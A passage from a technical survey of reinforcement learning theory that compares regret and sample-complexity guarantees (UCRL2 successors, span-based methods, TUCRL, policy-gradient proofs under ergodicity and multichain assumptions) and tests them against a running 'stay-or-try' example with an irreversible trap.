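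Their regret guarantee, of order T^(2/3) or slightly more, compares the agent with the best mentor from the agent's own current history, so it does not by itself count the loss from having entered a trap. A separate safety theorem shows that if an event has a short enough computable description, the agent's own optimising policy never causes it before a mentor does. This protects the agent from simply described traps that the mentors avoid. The random handovers to mentors become rare only slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the theorem's schedule, mentors control about 70% of steps around step one million and still about 4% around step one trillion.

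### Abstaining without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies what an agent can achieve with nobody to ask for help, in a bandit problem where actions have no effect on later situations. On each step the agent sees an input x and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It is positive at the origin, a familiar reference point, and its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them.

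Their impossibility proof has the same structure as the one for stay-or-try. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, and consider two environments. Committing yields a reward of 1 every time in the first and 1 − L·T in the second. An agent that never commits loses T in the first environment, and one that commits even once loses about L·T in the second. If the two environments are equally likely, the agent's expected regret is therefore proportional to T.

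Caution helps when most inputs lie closer to the origin. The algorithm abstains on inputs farther than ln T from the origin (about 14 for a million steps). With L = 1, an experiment within that distance can lose at most about 14 units. The algorithm divides this inner region into small cubes and commits in each until it has evidence that committing there is harmful. For inputs with n coordinates, its regret is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)) times a power of ln T, plus T times the probability that an input falls outside the region.

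This result does not carry over to traps. In its setting, the agent can learn about dangerous regions from their edges, where mistakes cause little loss, and Liaw and Plaut point out that any given loss becomes tolerable if T is large enough. In stay-or-try, the agent can also abstain by staying in W, but it has no smaller version of "try" to test first, and a longer run only increases the loss from falling into the trap.

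### Who would supply the information?

| Guarantee | Source of information | Other requirements | Possible supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor's action in the current state | Known policy class; reliable measure of similarity | A person ready to answer at once |
| Kosoy | The advisor's action | Finite list that includes the true environment | An expert who already avoids every trap |
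| Maillard and colleagues | Outcomes of a chosen policy | Finitely many states | An accurate simulator or an expendable copy |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Stretches of mentor control | Prior that includes the true environment | Human operators or a trusted AI system |
| Liaw and Plaut | Cheap trials near familiar inputs | Safe way to abstain; known L and noise level | The system's designer |

Kosoy considers prior knowledge a modest requirement for any task a person can do, because people already have the knowledge and only need a way to pass it on. That fits surgery or driving, where a human expert can take over. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have its own supervisor, and even a system that will eventually get help may have to act safely until help arrives. A mentor is also of limited use in states that nobody has visited. If no one has seen X, a mentor in W can recommend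 staying there, but knows no more than the agent about whether X is Good or Bad.

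## Does replacing the diameter by the bias span remove the problem?

Advisors, simulators and repeated runs give an agent information it can't gather on its own. Another line of research keeps the single unaided run but weakens the finite-diameter assumption. It measures a mistake by the reward lost rather than the time the agent needs to undo it, so the bias span H replaces the diameter D.

*Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues, 2018) explains why replacing the diameter by the bias span should help. The diameter is the number of steps an agent may need to recover from a bad state. The regret during that recovery depends on how much less reward the agent can collect from the bad state than from a good one, and this difference may be small even if recovery takes many steps.

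### A small span with a huge diameter

Suppose X in the Bad version of stay-or-try gives a reward of 0.49 per step instead of 0, and leads back to W with probability 0.0001 per step, so the diameter is 10,000. But an agent in X receives only 0.01 less reward per step than it would in W, so the bias span H is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. If X gave no reward, H would be 5,000.

The span can also be small when the diameter is infinite. In an example by Bartlett and Tewari, one state pays 1 − α per step, and an action there leads with probability ε to another state, which pays 1 forever and has no exit. An agent that starts in the poorer state loses α per step for 1/ε steps on average, so H = α/ε. For α = ε = 0.01, the span is 1. No policy leads back to the poorer state, so D is infinite, but the agent has no reason to return. (The printed example also lets the agent stay in the poorer state forever,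 which strictly puts it outside the weakly communicating class. Removing that option changes neither H nor D.)

Bartlett and Tewari prove that H is never larger than D in a weakly communicating MDP with rewards between 0 and 1. As in the proof for UCRL2, an agent in state s can first travel to a better state s′. On the way it misses at most g* per step, so

h*(s′) − h*(s) ≤ g* · (expected steps from s to s′).

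Only journeys to the state with the highest bias matter here. Bartlett and Tewari call the length of the longest one the one-way diameter, which is 100 steps in their example.

Jaksch and colleagues' lower bound of order √(DSAT) does not rule out replacing the diameter by the bias span in the regret bound, because the MDPs in its proof, as Fruit and colleagues point out, have a span of the same order as their diameter.

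### REGAL and the flaw in REGAL.D

UCRL2 plans for the plausible MDP with the highest gain. REGAL, the algorithm of Bartlett and Tewari, subtracts a penalty for the span and looks for the plausible MDP M that maximises

g*(M) − C·H(M).

REGAL has a proven regret bound of order H·S·√(AT) for weakly communicating MDPs, but the right value of its regularization weight C depends on how often the agent will use each action in the coming episode. The agent can't know this in advance, so it can't run REGAL with the values of C that the theorem requires.

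A variant called REGAL.C takes an upper limit on the span as input and considers only plausible MDPs within that limit. Nobody had an efficient way to solve the resulting problem either. Fruit and colleagues suspect it may not have a well-defined solution, because some of the MDPs within the limit may have a best gain that depends on the starting state.

REGAL.D was meant to need no limit. It guesses the length of an episode and doubles the guess whenever the episode turns out longer. In their paper on the TUCRL algorithm, Fruit and colleagues report a sign error in its proof. If L is the guessed length and ℓ the actual one, the proof needs the expression

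c·√ℓ − (c/√L)·ℓ

to be at most zero, where c is a positive constant. The proof replaces ℓ with L in both terms, and they cancel. But ℓ can be smaller than L, and putting the larger number into a term with a minus sign makes the expression smaller, so this step does not give an upper bound. For L = 1,024 and ℓ = 256, the expression equals 16c − 8c = 8c. The proof then multiplies it by the span of the optimistic model, which may be very large.

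Fruit and colleagues tried to repair the proof and failed. They conjectured that penalising the span might not be enough to learn in MDPs with infinite diameter. The error leaves REGAL.D without a guarantee, but it does not show that the algorithm performs badly.

### SCAL and EBF

SCAL, the algorithm of Fruit and colleagues, made the idea behind REGAL.C practical by limiting policies instead of models. It keeps every plausible MDP but considers only policies that have the same gain from every state and a bias span of at most H. Its planner works like UCRL2's extended value iteration but keeps the values of any two states within H of each other. Its regret is of order min(D, H)·√(ΓSAT), up to logarithmic factors, where Γ is again the largest number of possible next states.

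The limit on the span restricts how optimistic the planner can be. Suppose its model includes a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, which the agent can reach only through an action that gives no reward and succeeds with probability q. Under average reward, the plan to reach this state has a gain of 1 for any q above zero, however long the wait, but its span is 1/q. With H = 10, the planner cannot rely on such a plan if q is below 0.1.

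A limit that is too low can exclude the best policy. Fruit and colleagues give an example that amounts to the Good version of stay-or-try with an extra action leading from X back to W for no reward. The best policy goes to X and stays, with a gain of 1 and a span of 1. With a limit of 0.8, the best remaining policy leaves X with probability 1/9 on each step. Its gain is 0.8, so the agent loses 0.2 per step forever.

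*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* presents the algorithm EBF ("Estimate the Bias Function"). Its regret bound of order √(HSAT) matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but it also requires an upper limit on H. EBF gets the better bound by estimating differences in bias from the agent's own trajectories. If an agent acts optimally while going from s to s′, the sum of (reward − gain) over those steps is on average h*(s) − h*(s′). In the Bad version with p = 0.01, a return from X to W takes about 100 steps without reward, so the sum is about −50, which is h*(X) − h*(W).

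A real learner does not always act optimally and does not know the gain, so Zhang and Ji allow for an error that depends on the regret so far. They divide this error by the number of journeys from s to s′, so the estimate becomes precise only for pairs of states between which the agent travels often. If the agent can go from s to s′ but cannot return, it makes the journey at most once and learns almost nothing about the difference in bias.

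EBF's bound also contradicts a lower bound that Bartlett and Tewari had sketched, of order D′·√(SAT) for every T above SA, where D′ is the one-way diameter. That lower bound cannot hold as stated, because for T just above SA it exceeds T once D′ is large enough, and regret is never more than T.

### Learning without a limit on the span

In their TUCRL paper, Fruit and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could achieve regret that depends on H instead of D without prior knowledge, and took the flaw in REGAL.D as a hint that none could. Boone and Zhang (2024) gave such an algorithm, PMEVI-DT, in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*. It runs in polynomial time, needs no prior bound on H, and has regret of order √(HSAT) in weakly communicating MDPs.

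PMEVI-DT sets its own limit of T^(1/5) on the span and narrows it with estimates from journeys, much as EBF does. The theorem applies once this limit reaches the true span H, which requires T ≥ H⁵. For H = 50, that is about 310 million steps.

The regret bound also has a term of order H·S^(5/2)·A^(3/2)·T^(9/20), which grows more slowly than √T but starts out much larger. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) calculate in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that PMEVI-DT reaches the optimal rate only for T ≥ H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰. With 10 states, 4 actions and H = 20, that threshold is about 10⁶⁵ steps.

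Boone and Zhang also ran experiments on river-swim, a small standard test problem with a large diameter and span. On the five-state version, their planner performed almost identically to older planners when it had no prior information about the bias. Most of the regret arose early, before the agent could estimate any differences in bias. On a three-state version, correct prior information about these differences greatly reduced the early regret.

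FOCUS, the algorithm of Zamir and colleagues, shortens the early phase considerably. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes on the order of 80,000 steps to reach the optimal rate in the 10-state example if it is given H, and 1.6 million if it is not. Part of this difference is unavoidable. The extra terms in the regret can be as small as H·S²A when H is known, but no algorithm can get them below H²·SA when H is unknown. For H = 1,000, these bounds are 400,000 and 40 million.

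| Algorithm | Regret, up to logarithms | What it must be told about H | Efficient to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | D·S·√(AT) | Nothing | Yes |
| REGAL.C | H·S·√(AT) | An upper limit | No |
| SCAL | H·√(ΓSAT) | An upper limit | Yes |
| EBF | √(HSAT) | An upper limit | No |
| PMEVI-DT | √(HSAT) | Nothing | Yes |
| FOCUS | √(HSAT) | Nothing, though a limit shortens the early phase | Yes |

An upper bound on H is hard to obtain from data. Zurek and Chen prove that for any fixed number of samples, there are two four-state MDPs that cannot be reliably distinguished using that many samples, even though one has a span of 1 and the other has an arbitrarily large span.

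### The span of a trap

All these span-based guarantees assume a weakly communicating MDP, and whether that assumption holds cannot be determined from H. In the original Bad version, where X gives no reward, H is 1/(2p), which is 500,000 for p = 0.000001. At p = 0, where the agent can never leave X, H drops to 0.

This happens because the bias compares rewards with the gain from the agent's current state. An agent in an inescapable X earns 0 and its gain is also 0, so the loss of 0.5 per step does not affect the bias. The loss is instead the difference between the gains of W and X. Setting H = 0 in √(HSAT) would give zero regret, although every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T/4 in one of the two versions.

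Fruit and colleagues found the same jump in an example with two states, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1, where the agent switches states with probability θ at each step. The span is 1/(2θ) when θ is above zero and 0 when θ = 0. They used this example to question some regret bounds for posterior sampling that assume a common limit on the span of every MDP the agent might draw. If the agent's belief about θ is uniform between 0 and 1, it has a 0.05% chance of drawing an MDP with a span above 1,000, and no finite limit covers every draw.

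A limit on the span doesn't keep an optimistic agent out of X either. "Try" leads to X in one step, so a plan to choose "try" and then collect 1 per step forever has a span of only 1. SCAL with any limit of at least 1 allows this plan, and the agent soon carries it out. The limit discourages the agent from chasing states that seem hard to reach, but X is easy to reach and impossible to leave. The exact value of H would distinguish the two versions, since it is 0 in the Bad version and 1 in the Good one, but giving the agent that value would amount to telling it what X is like.

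The proof for FOCUS needs recovery only in its second step. Zamir and colleagues first set γ = 1 − 1/T and bound the algorithm's γ-regret, which compares the learner with the best it could do from its current state. This step requires no assumption about which states the agent can reach. They then convert the bound into one on ordinary regret, and the conversion requires a weakly communicating MDP. In the Bad version without a return, an agent that tries at once has a γ-regret of 0.5 but an ordinary regret of 0.5·T.

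### TUCRL and states that the agent can never reach

TUCRL (Truncated Upper-Confidence for Reinforcement Learning) seems to go further. Fruit and colleagues describe it as the first algorithm to explore efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. They designed it for state spaces that include impossible states, such as a Breakout wall with a hole only in its middle.

Mountain Car, a test problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, has such states too. Its state space usually includes every combination of a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. But the car cannot be moving right at the left edge, because it would have had to pick up that speed further left, outside the track.

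UCRL2 has linear regret when the state space includes states that the agent can never reach. The algorithm assigns the maximum reward to any state it has not visited, and assumes the highest probability of reaching that state that its data allow. This probability shrinks as the agent gathers data but never reaches zero. Under the average-reward criterion, even a tiny chance per step of reaching a permanent reward of 1 gives an average reward of 1, however long the wait. UCRL2 therefore keeps trying one policy after another to reach an unreachable state.

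The agent could simply ignore all states it has not yet visited, but it might then miss good states that it could reach. TUCRL compromises by ignoring a transition to an unvisited state once the agent has used the relevant action more than about

√(t/(SA))

times by step t without seeing that transition. With 10 states and 4 actions, the threshold is 158 uses after a million steps and 1,581 after 100 million. If the agent has used an action 500 times, TUCRL rules out its unseen transitions at the earlier point and allows them again at the later one. This rising threshold ensures that the agent eventually reconsiders rare transitions.

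With high probability, TUCRL's regret is of the order of

D_C·√(Γ_C·S_C·A·T) + D_C²·S³·A,

leaving out logarithms. The subscript C means that the diameter, the number of next states and the number of states refer only to the part of the environment where the agent can travel freely. The extra term covers an early phase in which regret may grow linearly. It contains the full number of states S, so impossible states still lengthen the guarantee's early phase.

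Fruit and colleagues tested TUCRL on a simulation of a taxi picking up and delivering passengers, in which 100 of the 500 states are unreachable. With these states included, the regret of UCRL2 grew linearly, while TUCRL learned. When the researchers removed them, UCRL2 and TUCRL performed similarly, and SCAL did better than TUCRL because it was given an upper bound on the span. For these runs they shrank the confidence intervals to 1% of their theoretical width, so the experiments illustrate the method but do not test the guarantee.

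In a three-state environment with one unreachable state, TUCRL's regret rose in jumps. Each jump came from an episode in which the algorithm again allowed transitions to the unreachable state and the agent tried to reach it. The jumps became less frequent, but regret kept growing as √T, whereas SCAL's regret appeared to grow logarithmically.

### Why regret without prior knowledge cannot stay logarithmic

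Fruit and colleagues prove that this weakness is not specific to TUCRL. In their example, an agent in state x can take a familiar action that gives a reward of ½, or a speculative action that gives no reward but leads to state y with probability ε. In y, the agent can receive a reward of 1 per step forever. The familiar action is best if ε is 0, since y is then unreachable, but the speculative action is best in the long run for any positive ε.

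Suppose an algorithm's regret at ε = 0 is at most 10·ln(T). Each speculative action loses ½, so the agent can take at most about 20·ln(T) of them on average, or 276 in a million steps. If ε is actually 0.001, the agent sees no difference until it reaches y, and all 276 attempts miss y with probability 76%. The agent needs about 1,000 attempts to have a good chance of reaching y, and at a rate of 20·ln(T) these take e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, steps. Until then, its regret is likely to grow by ½ on nearly every step.

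The theorem states that, in general, no algorithm can have logarithmic regret at ε = 0 and also keep the linear phase polynomial in 1/ε for every positive ε. The logarithmic regret and the exponentially long linear phase thus occur in different environments, which the agent cannot tell apart. If the agent instead makes about √T attempts, it makes 1,000 of them within a million steps, but its regret grows as √T when y does not exist. Fruit and colleagues prefer this trade-off, and TUCRL makes it. SCAL avoids the trade-off because a limit on H lets the agent disregard any ε below 1/H.

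None of these environments contains a trap. A failed attempt leaves the agent in x, where it can try again. The theorem is about how often it should try again.

### What Assumption 1 leaves out

The claim that TUCRL can learn in any finite MDP depends on Assumption 1 in Fruit and colleagues' paper. For weakly communicating MDPs, the agent must start in the communicating set. For multichain MDPs, it must be able to return to its starting state from every state it can reach. All other states may have any structure, because they "will never be visited by definition".

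"Non-communicating" in the paper's title therefore covers environments with states the agent cannot reach, but not reachable traps. In stay-or-try without a return, an agent in W can reach X but cannot get back, so Assumption 1 fails. If the agent starts in X, the assumption holds, but its regret is then relative only to the best gain from X.

The assumption also excludes harmless one-way passages on the agent's path. An agent that starts before such a passage can't return to its starting state, even if all the states beyond the passage communicate. Fruit and colleagues leave this case open.

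TUCRL's rule for discarding transitions does not protect the agent from a trap. It discards a transition only after the agent has taken the action many times without seeing that transition, but in the Bad version the agent falls into X the first time it takes the action.

### General MDPs and the freedom to sample

Zurek and Chen cover MDPs with reachable traps and use an example to show why the span is not enough. In one state, a safe action leads to a reward of 0.5 per step forever. A risky action gives a reward of 1 and usually leaves the agent where it is, but with probability 1/1,000 it leads to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. The best gain is 0.5 and the span is 0, yet a learner that draws 1,000 samples of the risky action has a 37% chance of never seeing the trap.

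Zurek and Chen prove that the number of samples needed must grow with B, the longest expected time in transient states, even when the span is 0. Here B is 1,000, which is also roughly how far ahead a planner must look. With γ = 0.99, always taking the risky action is worth about 91 and always taking the safe one about 50, so even a planner with a perfect model of the environment takes the risky action and eventually ends up in the trap. It prefers the safe action only when 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about 1,000.

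Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, settle how many samples a learner needs when it knows only a limit on the span. The learner observes every action in every state the same number of times, builds a model from the observed frequencies, and solves it with a discount factor chosen to suit H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy is within ε of the best gain if the total number of samples is of the order of

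S·A·H·log(SA/δ)/ε².

Their lower bound is of the same order for learners that fix the number of samples in advance. For 10 states, 4 actions, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 13,400 samples per action in each state. The number in the theorem is about 840,000 times as large, though Zurek and Chen did not try to make its constant small. They also prove a version with D in place of H, for which the learner needs to know neither D nor H. Both results hold only for weakly communicating MDPs, so they don't cover the example with the risky action.

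In both papers, the learner has a generative model and knows all the rewards beforehand. It can therefore sample the risky action 10,000 times, see about ten falls and choose the safe action without losing any reward. An agent that learns by acting sees only one fall, because it then stays in the trap.

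## What do average-reward and policy-gradient proofs assume about mixing?

UCRL2 and its successors keep records for every action in every state, which is impractical when there are millions of states. Policy-gradient methods instead represent the policy with parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly change θ in the direction that raises the gain. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how good they are.

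Most average-reward proofs for policy-gradient methods assume more than a finite diameter. They require the MDP to be ergodic in the strict sense, so that every policy keeps visiting every state. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) describes this assumption as often difficult to verify or justify in practice.

### Uniform ergodicity

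The proofs use ergodicity in a quantitative form called uniform ergodicity. It means that every policy forgets its starting state at a common geometric rate:

‖ P_π^t(s, ·) − d_π ‖ ≤ C·ρ^t for every state s, every policy π and every number of steps t.

P_π^t(s, ·) is the probability distribution of the agent's state t steps after starting from s, and d_π is the long-run distribution, which doesn't depend on s. The constants C and ρ < 1 are the same for all policies.

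*Regret Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithm* (Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2023) expresses this speed with two numbers. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which the distance on the left is at most ¼, for the slowest policy and the worst starting state. Unlike E3's return mixing time, it concerns the agent's state and not just its average reward. The hitting time t_hit is the largest value of 1/d_π(s) over all policies and states. If t_hit is 100, every policy spends at least 1% of its time in every state.

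Even with a return probability of p = 0.01, the Bad version of stay-or-try is not ergodic. It becomes ergodic if the agent must choose "try" in W with a probability q of at least 0.01. Then t_mix is 36, and t_hit is 101 because the policy that visits W least often, which always tries, returns there once every 101 steps on average.

### What the assumption does in a proof

Gradient methods depend on small changes in θ having small effects on the gain. In the Bad version with a return, the gain is

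g(q) = 0.5·(1 − q)·p/(p + q).

For p = 0.01, raising q from 0 to 0.001 lowers the gain from 0.5 to 0.454. For p = 0.000001, the same change lowers it to 0.0005. If return is impossible (p = 0), the gain from W drops from 0.5 at q = 0 to 0 at any positive q, so it has no gradient at q = 0. In an ergodic MDP, the long-run distribution d_π changes smoothly with the policy, so the gain does too.

Ergodicity also keeps value estimates finite. The critic estimates the policy's bias, an undiscounted sum over all future steps, which is not automatically bounded. If the influence of the starting state decays geometrically, so do the terms, and the sum is at most on the order of t_mix.

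Finally, the learner can treat distant parts of one run as nearly independent samples. Bai and colleagues' algorithm keeps the policy fixed for an epoch and finds stretches of 4·t_mix·log₂(T) steps that start in the same state, separated by gaps at least as long. It averages their rewards to estimate how much better each action is than the policy's usual choice, then updates the policy parameters θ once. The agent must return to the same state many times, which the finite hitting time guarantees.

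The learner therefore needs neither optimism nor a rule for reaching unknown states, such as E3's, because any policy it follows will visit them. It also doesn't have to find a way back after a bad step, because the effect of the step fades within a few mixing times whatever the learner does next, so the loss is of order t_mix. These proofs don't show how a learner should explore, since they assume an environment in which every policy visits all the states.

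### Rates for ergodic MDPs

Bai and colleagues proved the first regret bound for policy gradients with general parameterization under average reward. The bound is of order T^(3/4), plus a term proportional to T if the policy class cannot represent a good enough policy. Without that term, the regret per step falls as T^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes a run 10,000 times as long.

The algorithm has to know t_mix and t_hit in advance, because they determine the length of an epoch:

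16·t_hit·t_mix·√T·(log₂ T)².

In the ergodic version of stay-or-try, an epoch is longer than the whole run unless T exceeds about 3 × 10¹⁶, so in any shorter run the agent would never complete its first change of policy. The theorem is about very long runs, as are many of the bounds for UCRL2's successors.

Later work improved the regret to order √T. Ganesh and Aggarwal list a policy-gradient algorithm, PHAPG, that achieves this rate but still assumes an ergodic MDP. Their own algorithm, NAC-B, achieves the same order under the weaker unichain assumption, which allows transient states and periodic behaviour. The state distribution of a periodic process never settles, but its average over time converges to the long-run distribution, so NAC-B averages over batches of about √T steps.

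Two other constants replace the mixing time in this bound. C_hit is the longest expected time to enter the policy's recurrent class, and C_tar is the expected time to reach a state drawn at random from the long-run distribution. Apart from logarithms, other constants and errors of approximation, the regret is of order

√T·( (C_hit + C_tar)²·C_tar + C_tar ).

If the policy class for the Bad version with p = 0.01 includes "stay" and policies close to it, both constants equal 1/p, or 100. The factor in front of √T grows as 1/p³ and is about four million here, so the expression falls below T only after 1.6 × 10¹³ steps.

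Other papers measure the number of samples instead of regret. In *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026), the cost of a critic with accuracy ε is of the order of

(S·t_mix³ + S·A·t_mix²)/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 4 actions, t_mix = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10 million samples, compared with 32 million for the earlier rate of S·A·t_mix³/ε². The new rate is the best possible for policy-gradient methods whose critic must be accurate for every policy. Model-based planning does not need such a critic, so this limit does not apply to it.

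Mixing can also help under discounted reward. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning for Mixing Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2023) assumes a generative model, which lets the learner sample every state, so mixing only reduces statistical noise. In general, the number of samples needed grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. If all optimal policies mix within t_mix steps, it grows only as t_mix/(1 − γ)², a tenfold reduction for γ = 0.99 and t_mix = 10. If only one optimal policy is known to mix, the bound contains t_mix² instead, and the reduction disappears in this example.

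### Proofs that need only weak communication

Ergodicity is still a common assumption in 2026. *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), which studies neural networks and constraints on long-run cost, requires every stationary policy to induce an irreducible, aperiodic Markov chain. According to Bai and colleagues, policy-gradient proofs are hard to extend to weakly communicating MDPs because the state distribution need not converge geometrically. The mixing time therefore no longer bounds the values, and it's unclear how to estimate the gradient without a lasting error.

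Q-learning has turned out to be easier to free from the assumption. It keeps an estimate for each action in each state and moves it a little towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, choose discount factors that depend on the iteration so that the estimates approach the best gain. Discounting makes errors shrink from one update to the next, which in undiscounted methods is usually the job of mixing. Up to logarithms, the method needs

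S·A·H³/ε³

samples to estimate the best gain in a weakly communicating MDP. The bias span H is at most of the order of t_mix, and it can be much smaller.

With 10 states, 4 actions, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 320 million samples. The bound for finding a near-optimal policy contains H⁵/ε⁵ and gives about 1.3 × 10¹³ samples, which several agents can divide among themselves. The learner again has a generative model, so Jiao and colleagues have replaced the assumption that every policy explores with access to this simulator.

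*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) also uses a generative model. Distributionally robust learning looks for a policy that performs well under the worst transition probabilities within a distance δ of the nominal ones. Earlier sample-size guarantees for average reward required irreducible, uniformly ergodic or unichain MDPs. The paper's guarantees require only weak communication, and not even that for some distance measures, such as total variation.

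A guarantee of this kind can apply to an environment with a trap, such as the Bad version of Stay-or-try without a return. If δ is 0.01 in total variation, the worst-case environment can move an agent that stays in W to X with a probability of 1% per step. The agent then eventually falls into X under any policy, so the robust gain is 0 from both states. The best gain no longer depends on the starting state, as the theorem requires, but only because the worst case reduces the long-run average reward of staying in W to 0.

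Roger (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, pulls the learned policy towards a given reference policy that mixes well, so the environment need not mix by itself. In Roger's numerical studies, a strongly mixing reference policy improves both convergence and exploration, especially in environments with severe bottlenecks.

A reference policy chosen without regard to reward could be disastrous if there is a trap, even if the policy mixes fast. In stay-or-try without a return, the policy that always tries mixes completely in one step, because the agent is then in X wherever it started. Fast mixing only means that the starting state soon stops mattering, and an inescapable trap can cause this.

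### Policy gradients in multichain MDPs

Lee and Ryu extend policy gradients to multichain MDPs, which can contain reachable traps. They work with positive policies, which give every action in every state a probability above zero. The same transitions are possible under every positive policy, though their probabilities differ, so all positive policies have the same transient states and the same recurrent classes.

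This lets Lee and Ryu define two measures of how often a policy visits a state. The recurrent visitation measure d(s) is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends in s, which is zero for a transient state. The transient visitation measure δ(s) is the expected total number of visits to a transient state s before the agent leaves it for good. Their gradient theorem has a term for each:

∇J = Σ over recurrent s of d(s)·Σ over a of ∇π(a | s)·Q(s, a)
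 + Σ over transient s of δ(s)·Σ over a of ∇π(a | s)·PJ(s, a).

J is the gain averaged over the possible starting states. Q(s, a) measures how much reward the agent collects relative to its gain after taking action a in state s, and PJ(s, a) is its expected gain after that action. In a recurrent state, the agent can no longer change regions, so its actions affect only the reward it collects there. In a transient state, its actions affect which region it ends up in. If there is only one region, PJ is the same for every action and the second line vanishes, which leaves the classical theorem for unichain MDPs.

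Suppose one action in state F leads to a region with reward 1 per step and a second leads to a region with reward 0. The agent visits F once, so δ(F) = 1, and PJ is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The gradient raises the probability of the first action.

Lee and Ryu prove that the gain is continuous as long as the policy stays positive, so it can jump only where some action's probability reaches zero. Their algorithm avoids these points by clipping, which keeps every action's probability at or above a fixed α. Clipping also keeps the visitation measures bounded. In the Bad version without a return, an agent that starts in W visits W an average of 1/q times before it falls, and this number would grow without limit as q approached zero.

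With exact knowledge of the MDP and a constant step size, the algorithm approaches the best clipped policy at a rate of 1/k after k updates. Suitably growing step sizes make the convergence geometric, but choosing them requires a constant that depends on the MDP. If the learner must estimate everything from a generative model, the sample bounds for a fixed α grow as 1/ε¹³ with constant step sizes and 1/ε⁶ with growing ones.

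The algorithm finds a policy that Lee and Ryu call ε-optimal "with respect to positive policies", meaning that its gain is within ε of the highest value that positive policies can reach or approach. This value equals the true optimum in weakly communicating MDPs and in Lee and Ryu's two multichain test problems. In one of these problems, Toll Collector, the true optimum is 1, and the best clipped policy has a gain of (1 − α)/(1 + α), which is 0.818 for α = 0.1 and 0.998 for α = 0.001.

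### The best positive policy in stay-or-try

When there is a trap, the best value with respect to positive policies can be far below the true optimum. The Bad version without a return is an example under Lee and Ryu's definitions, though not one they give. A positive policy chooses "try" with some probability q above zero each time the agent is in W, so the agent falls with probability 1, after 1/q steps on average. Every positive policy therefore has a gain of 0, which makes the best value with respect to positive policies 0, while the true optimum from W is 0.5.

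The gradient is zero as well. W is transient under every positive policy, and both of its actions lead to an eventual gain of 0, so PJ provides no basis for preferring either. If the algorithm starts with equal probabilities for "stay" and "try", it leaves them unchanged. The resulting policy falls after two steps on average and is exactly optimal among positive policies.

This differs from the fork at F because the agent passes through F only once. If it takes the wrong action there with probability α, its expected gain is 1 − α, which approaches the optimum as α shrinks. In W, the best policy must avoid the same irreversible action on every step, so a policy that takes it with any fixed positive probability per step will eventually take it with probability 1.

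If X leads back to W with probability p per step, clipping loses only part of the gain. The best clipped policy then chooses "try" with probability α, and its gain is:

| Return probability p | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 | Never tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.450 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.248 | 0.454 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

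For weakly communicating MDPs, Lee and Ryu give a value of α that keeps the loss from clipping to at most ε/2. In this example, that value is about 0.0005 when p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. It shrinks roughly in proportion to p, and when p = 0, no positive α is small enough.

These results matter for deep reinforcement learning because its policies often end in a softmax layer, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of a score. Lee and Ryu point out that such algorithms search only among positive policies. With finite scores, an action's probability is never zero, but it can be very small. If "stay" scores 10 points higher than "try", the agent chooses "try" about once in 22,000 steps. With a 20-point lead, it does so about once in 485 million steps.

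For a run of limited length, a large enough lead may be all the agent needs. If q is one in a million, the agent has only about a 1% chance of falling within 10,000 steps. But this policy has a gain of 0, the same as a policy with q = 0.5. A discounted objective does separate policies with different q. With γ = 0.99, the value from W is 0.5 for q = 0.5, 24.9 for q = 0.01 and 45.5 for q = 0.001, so the gradient points towards a smaller q. However, the learner needs data from X to estimate that gradient, and it cannot collect that data safely in a single run.

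In other theorems, the choice of policy class can keep the same loss out of the regret. Ganesh and Aggarwal impose the unichain condition only on the policies in the learner's class and measure regret against the best gain within that class. If every policy in the class tries with probability at least 1%, the Bad version without a return satisfies this condition, because X is the only recurrent class under each policy. The best gain in the class is then 0, and an agent that falls into X on its first step has no regret by this measure.

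## Why does optimism lead an agent towards unknown and possibly fatal states?

Policy-gradient proofs can do without an exploration mechanism because they assume that every policy visits every state. R-max and UCRL2 rely on optimism to lead the agent to new states. An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment it considers possible. Either it receives the reward it expected, or it learns that its guess was wrong and drops it. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe R-max's policy as "always either optimal or it leads to efficient learning". The argument for the learning case assumes that the agent can still act after discovering its mistake.

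### What an untried action is worth

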